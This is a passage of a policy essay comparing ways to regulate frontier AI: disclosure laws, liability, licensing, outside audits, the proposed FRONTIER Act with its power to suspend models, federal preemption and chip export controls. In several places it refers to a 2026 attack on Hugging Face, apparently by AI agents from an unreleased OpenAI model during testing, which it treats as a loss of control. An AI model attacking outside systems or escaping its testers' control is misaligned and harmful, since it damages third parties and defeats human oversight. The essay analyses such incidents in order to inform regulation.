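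The Commission would do best to ask how Northmere reached its estimate. Innocent repetition of calculations could explain a gap of perhaps 50% between the chips' total and the total Northmere declared, but not a gap of 100%. Article 91 covers model providers, so the Commission would have to get the cloud bills from Northmere. Northmere could forge them, but that would be riskier than filing a low estimate, because the cloud company has the originals.

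## Comparison with licensing, liability, audits and control of chips

Registration and disclosure laws give officials information about a model but rarely the power to stop it. If New York discovered Northmere's unregistered model, for example, the company could pay a fine, file the form and go on selling the model. Governments can also require a licence, let victims sue, send in outside auditors or restrict the supply of chips.

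| | Registration and disclosure | Licensing | Liability | Outside audits | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the authority already know? | Whom to cover and what to ask | How safe a model must be, and how to test it | Little in advance; a court later needs proof of cause and usually of fault | What auditors should check and who is fit to do it | Which chips matter and who is buying them |
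| When does it act? | Mostly before harm; incident reports come after | Before training or release | After harm, though fear of a lawsuit works earlier | At intervals, often after release | Before training |
| Can it stop a model? | No | Yes | Sometimes, if a court orders it | Only if an authority acts on the findings | It can stop or slow training, but not the use of a finished model |
| What does it cost developers and newcomers? | Little; thresholds spare most newcomers | A lot, in delay and fees, and most for newcomers | Little until someone sues | A moderate amount each year | A lot for blocked buyers and for chip makers |
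| How does it fare against irreversible harm? | Well only if someone acts on the information | Well, if the tests work | Badly, because money comes too late | Better than disclosure alone, if auditors find the fault in time | Well as a delay, badly once the weights exist |
| How easily can a government undo it? | Easily, though it can't take back published facts | By repeal, which licence holders may resist | By statute or a new court ruling | Easily | Quickly, but it can't recall chips it let go |

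### Liability

Under liability, the government lets developers choose their own precautions, but people who are harmed can sue. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with rules set in advance. He argued that the choice between them depends on whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

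Liability lets a company choose its own precautions and makes it pay for the harm its mistakes cause. This makes sense when the company understands its product better than regulators do. Frontier developers do know far more than regulators about their models, which favours liability, but their advantage is smaller than a ladder maker's because they often can't tell what their own models can do.

Liability alone gives a company too little incentive to prevent harms larger than it can pay for. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion, and a $100 million precaution would cut the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by $500 million but the developer's by only $20 million, because the developer can lose at most $20 billion. A board that cared only about money would therefore reject it. Compulsory insurance would help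 somewhat, but insurers can run out of money too.

Victims can't sue if they don't know who harmed them. If a criminal used stolen weights to plan an attack, investigators might never learn which model had helped. With a 25% chance of a successful lawsuit, Larkfield's $20 million incentive falls to $5 million. Incident reports and retained documents would raise that chance, so disclosure laws can make liability more effective. The attack on Hugging Face was an easy case because the victim had the skill to investigate and the agents left thousands of traces, but California still didn't sue OpenAI until four months later.

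Liability costs less to run than registration, because courts have work to do only when someone sues, while taxpayers or companies have to fund a regulator even in a year without accidents. The difference is small, since a few specialists could read all the filings of ten large developers.

In Shavell's analysis, knowledge and running costs generally favour liability, and the other two considerations favour regulation. Liability therefore seems adequate for harms such as a chatbot's bad advice costing a customer a lot of money. For a catastrophe, the limits on what a company can pay matter far more than the saving on officials' salaries. Shavell also argued for using liability and regulation together. He opposed treating compliance with a rule as an automatic defence in court, because a company would then have no reason to do more than the rule required.

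### Licensing

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the best-known case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They started from three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. It is hard to stop people from misusing a model once it is on the market. And a model can spread quickly, through theft, publication or imitation. If all three are true, a government that waits for evidence of harm may no longer be able to do anything about the model.

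"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers are doing, and some way of making developers comply. One option for compliance was to require a licence to release a frontier model, or even to train one. Registration and licensing are part of the same system under this plan, because an authority has to know who is building frontier models before it can tell who needs a licence.

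The case for licensing is persuasive about timing, but licensing depends on accurate tests. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year, one of them is dangerous, and the authority judges correctly 90% of the time. The authority will probably stop the dangerous model, but it will also stop about four safe ones. That may be worthwhile if the dangerous model could kill thousands, but not if the worst likely outcome is a data breach.

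#### Capture, delay and open models

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Anderljung and colleagues recognised this danger. A licensing authority would need experts in frontier models, many of whom work for the leading developers or might want to later. Those developers could also steer the authority towards tests that suit them. If approval cost $20 million, that would be 1% of Larkfield's annual revenue but 40% of a rival's if the rival earned $50 million a year, so an established company might welcome the expense. Companies have less reason to capture a register, because the official who runs it cannot grant or withhold approval.

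Delay is also harmful when the best models change every few months. If each review took six months, a developer might finish its next model before it could sell the current one, and customers would have to keep using an older model that might be less safe. A strict deadline would limit the delay, but an understaffed office would then have to approve models it hadn't examined.

Licensing is harder for open-weight models. An authority can normally make a licence depend on good conduct after release, such as watching for misuse or withdrawing a faulty version. A developer that has published its weights can do neither, because strangers have copies. The authority would have to get its decision right the first time, and refusing a licence at home wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a similar model published abroad. Opponents see this as a reason not to require licences for open models, but it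 is also a reason to be more careful before publishing weights, since nobody can take them back. A disclosure law doesn't resolve this disagreement, but it allows a developer to publish a model's weights even after reporting that the model is dangerous.

### Outside audits

Audits fall between disclosure and licensing. The developer can release its model without approval, but an outsider examines its safety work. Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Under SB 315, large frontier developers must undergo audits from January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. An auditor could then look for broken promises without waiting for a complaint.

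Congress is considering a more elaborate version. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists sections on workforce and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. The sponsors introduced the frontier safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July.

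The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and then sorts developers by what they earned and spent over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
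| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Registration, a published framework, a yearly audit, summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

These tiers partly adopt Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating companies by their spending. But the heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, so a start-up that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would avoid them. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would be a problem if small distilled models became dangerous.

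The incident definition is much better than the one in state law because it covers theft of a model's weights and loss of control whether or not anyone gets hurt. Larkfield would have to report a theft of its weights even if the guard was not injured. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control.

#### What the auditors would check

Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer kept its own promises. If Larkfield promised outside laboratories three weeks with a model but gave them only one, the auditor should notice, because it would have access to the records. But if Larkfield's framework included no promise about outside laboratories, Larkfield would pass. Larkfield would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

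A licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's safety measures are good enough. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it. The verifier would also have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of deciding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

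Under the bill, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster, a verifier who puts the chance of disaster at 1% would count the risk as $10 billion and pass it, while one who puts the chance at 10% would count $100 billion and fail it. Nobody can yet measure such a probability well enough to tell which verifier is right. The standard is also permissive, because many people would object to a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster however useful the model was.

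The developer chooses and pays its verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, told a December panel that his colleagues are asking how to prevent such conflicts in AI audits, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. The bill addresses the conflict by licensing verifiers, requiring them to be independent of the industry, and revoking the licence of any verifier whose approved models turn out not to be safe enough.

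The bill then weakens that pressure by protecting verifiers, though not developers, from lawsuits. If a verifier carelessly missed an obvious fault and a catastrophe followed, victims could sue it only by showing, to a demanding standard of proof, wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Few firms would take on the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but this immunity removes liability from the people whose carelessness the public would find hardest to detect. A cap on damages would have been a better compromise.

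#### The power to stop a model

Unlike most disclosure laws, the FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

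The order would also cover any new model trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the suspension by distilling the model. Under the test that separates registration from licensing, the bill creates a register with a power to suspend, much like Hadfield's.

### Federal preemption and the bill's prospects

For three years, the June draft would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on how developers build models. Roll Call (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling this a "generational mistake". He said it would turn the current floor under state law into a "federal ceiling". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) mentions a letter against the preemption from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states.

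The July bill covers a narrower area but sets no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the bill's targets. A state might argue that a law already in force isn't "new", so the wording could be disputed in court. General laws would still apply, including the ones California is using against OpenAI. California's AB 2013 probably would too, because the training data summaries it requires aren't about catastrophic risk.

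As introduced, the bill would replace Illinois's own audits with federal audits for every state and apply the better incident definition nationwide. The danger is that Congress might then leave the law unchanged for years while states could no longer fix it.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Under a summary she released on 19 November, states could keep laws more protective than the federal one, but the full text was still unreleased ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This meets Carson's main objection but raises the question of which laws count as more protective. Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours, but only when someone had been injured. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one but its definition of an incident would be narrower, so each side could claim to have the more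 protective law.

Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the rewrite also covers recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI with few people taking part. Developers would have to disclose such work and have it audited. This would fill a gap. If Larkfield's model designed a much better training method, customers might not see the result for a year, and no transparency report would be due in the meantime. Defining the work to be disclosed will be hard. Engineers at every large developer already use AI to write code, so officials would learn very little from a duty that covered all such help. A more useful report would describe which decisions the company had handed to AI, such as which experiments to run or when to stop a training run.

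The bill is still a long way from becoming law. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November, but he hasn't signed on to the rewrite, and Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without him. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the bill will have to be reintroduced.

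The Democrats, who seem keener on regulation, take over both chambers in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four more senators to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

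### Controls on chips

Chip controls apply at an earlier stage, when the government judges the buyer of the hardware rather than a model. Under American export rules, a company needs a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department can deny the buyer those chips by refusing the licence, whereas a register would only record what the buyer did with them.

Records released in November show that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent, Lau and colleagues report. If each of Tencent's chips performed an effective 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as in Larkfield's case, together they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 19 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, so a run that depended on them couldn't have started. Nvidia said that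 it had since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China.

Controls on chips often delay training. Larkfield's run of 3 × 10^26 operations took 87 days on 100,000 chips. With a tenth of the chips, it would take 870 days, or almost two and a half years. If better methods tripled training efficiency each year, they would make up for a tenfold cut in chips in about two years.

Buyers can also get round the controls. Until an interim rule of 16 November, Chinese developers could rent computing power on restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist. Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Officials can't easily recall a chip once it has left the country. Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud providers must verify where its chips are,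 which would at least make diversion easier to notice.

Export controls have a more basic limitation as a response to the dangers of frontier AI, because they don't apply to an American company that buys chips for a data centre in Texas. To stop a domestic training run this way, Congress would have to require a licence to buy or use large numbers of chips at home, which would raise most of the same objections as licensing models. Chip controls also apply equally to careful and careless developers, so they would block a medical research project as readily as a dangerous experiment.

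Policy on chips can change quickly. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company. Members of Congress are now trying to write tighter limits into the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Foreign rivals can plan around a permanent ban more easily than around one that changes with each administration, but the government could no longer use sales of those chips as leverage in negotiations.

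### Disclosure first, stronger rules later

Many supporters of disclosure see it as a first step. They argue that governments don't yet know which rules would work, so they should collect information now and write stronger rules when they understand the problem. This approach works only if the information leads to better rules, legislators act on it, and there is enough time.

#### Better rules

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles and make the rules more specific over time. But they also want regulators and outside experts to watch developers closely from the start, and they call for an urgent effort to build regulators' abilities. Their advice supports learning before writing detailed rules, but not relying on disclosure alone.

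The 2026 attack on Hugging Face made it clear that California's definition of an incident was too narrow, and the state's November recommendations would widen it. The evidence came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's published account and outside investigators, rather than from reports filed under SB 53, which Cal OES thought didn't apply. Legislators will learn more from disclosure laws that require reports of events like this one.

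Lawmakers who know about an incident can still write a rule that doesn't cover it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model would extend to development and internal use. Congress would have to reconcile the two bills, because the FRONTIER Act would make its own suspension power the only federal one for imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly referred to it.

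#### Legislators who act

Legislators have more reason to act than they did a year ago. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey from early 2026 in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Illinois has added audits to its disclosure requirements, which is the kind of progress we would expect if the argument is right.

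Other laws have moved in the opposite direction. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with a version based on giving notice, before the original had been tested in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC said that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements". California's SB 53 also followed the veto of a stronger bill. Both states settled for disclosure after legislators or a governor rejected stricter rules. Disclosure may still lead to stronger rules there, but this history is a reason not to assume that it will.

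By mid-September, none of the eleven bills that cleared the Science Committee had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, complained that Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm before acting. A system designed to warn of harm in advance is of little use if Congress waits for the harm before acting.

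#### Enough time

Even a successful bill takes a long time to have its full effect. Suppose the president signed the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, on 1 March 2027. The rules for licensing verifiers would be due by late August. If the Commerce Department licensed a verifier that same day, which is optimistic, very large developers would have until late August 2028, 18 months after the signing, to hire one. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would by then use eight times as much compute as when the bill was signed.

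The emergency power has no such waiting period, so the secretary could use it as soon as the bill became law. Because the same law contains both this power and the reporting duties, the argument depends less on future legislators. Officials who learned something alarming could act at once, and Congress could take longer over the detailed standards.

How much the wait matters depends on what one expects to happen during it. Someone who thinks there is a 0.5% chance each year of a catastrophe that stronger rules would prevent accepts a chance of about 1.5% by waiting three years. Someone who thinks such catastrophes are decades away will see little risk in spending three years learning how to avoid a bad law. The argument for disclosure first is therefore strongest for harms that society can repair, such as fraud or a limited data breach, and weakest for those it can't.

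### Critics and developers

Some critics want more than information. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a plan in November that combines mandatory incident reports, government power to halt dangerous models, and liability rules. The combination is sensible because officials can use the reports to decide when to halt a model, and liability gives developers a reason to be careful in cases that officials miss.

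Others think that disclosure already goes too far. Fiefia's 2026 bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and let whistleblowers sue. The White House told a leading state senator that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. CCIA argues on economic grounds, estimating that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption, and it covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence of what reporting duties for a handful of companies would cost.

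People who fear that disclosure rules will lead to stricter ones have better evidence. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and within seven months a bipartisan bill in Congress proposed adding audits, licensed verifiers and a power to suspend models. But moving to stricter rules is overreach only if those rules are unjustified, and the attack on Hugging Face gave legislators a fair reason to want them.

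Most large developers now say they want some regulation. Liccardo said that both developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and that companies and governments coordinate the pace of development. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive and suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Developers also have a commercial interest in dealing with a single national law instead of many state ones, so their support for federal rules doesn't show that they would accept strict ones.

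On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord goes further than California's SB 53, which doesn't require an audit, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. A company could dismiss its auditor, and no court would penalize it for breaking the accord. If the company kept telling the public that an auditor was checking how it managed catastrophic risk, California could sue it under SB 53 for making a misleading statement, unless Congress had preempted SB 53 by then.
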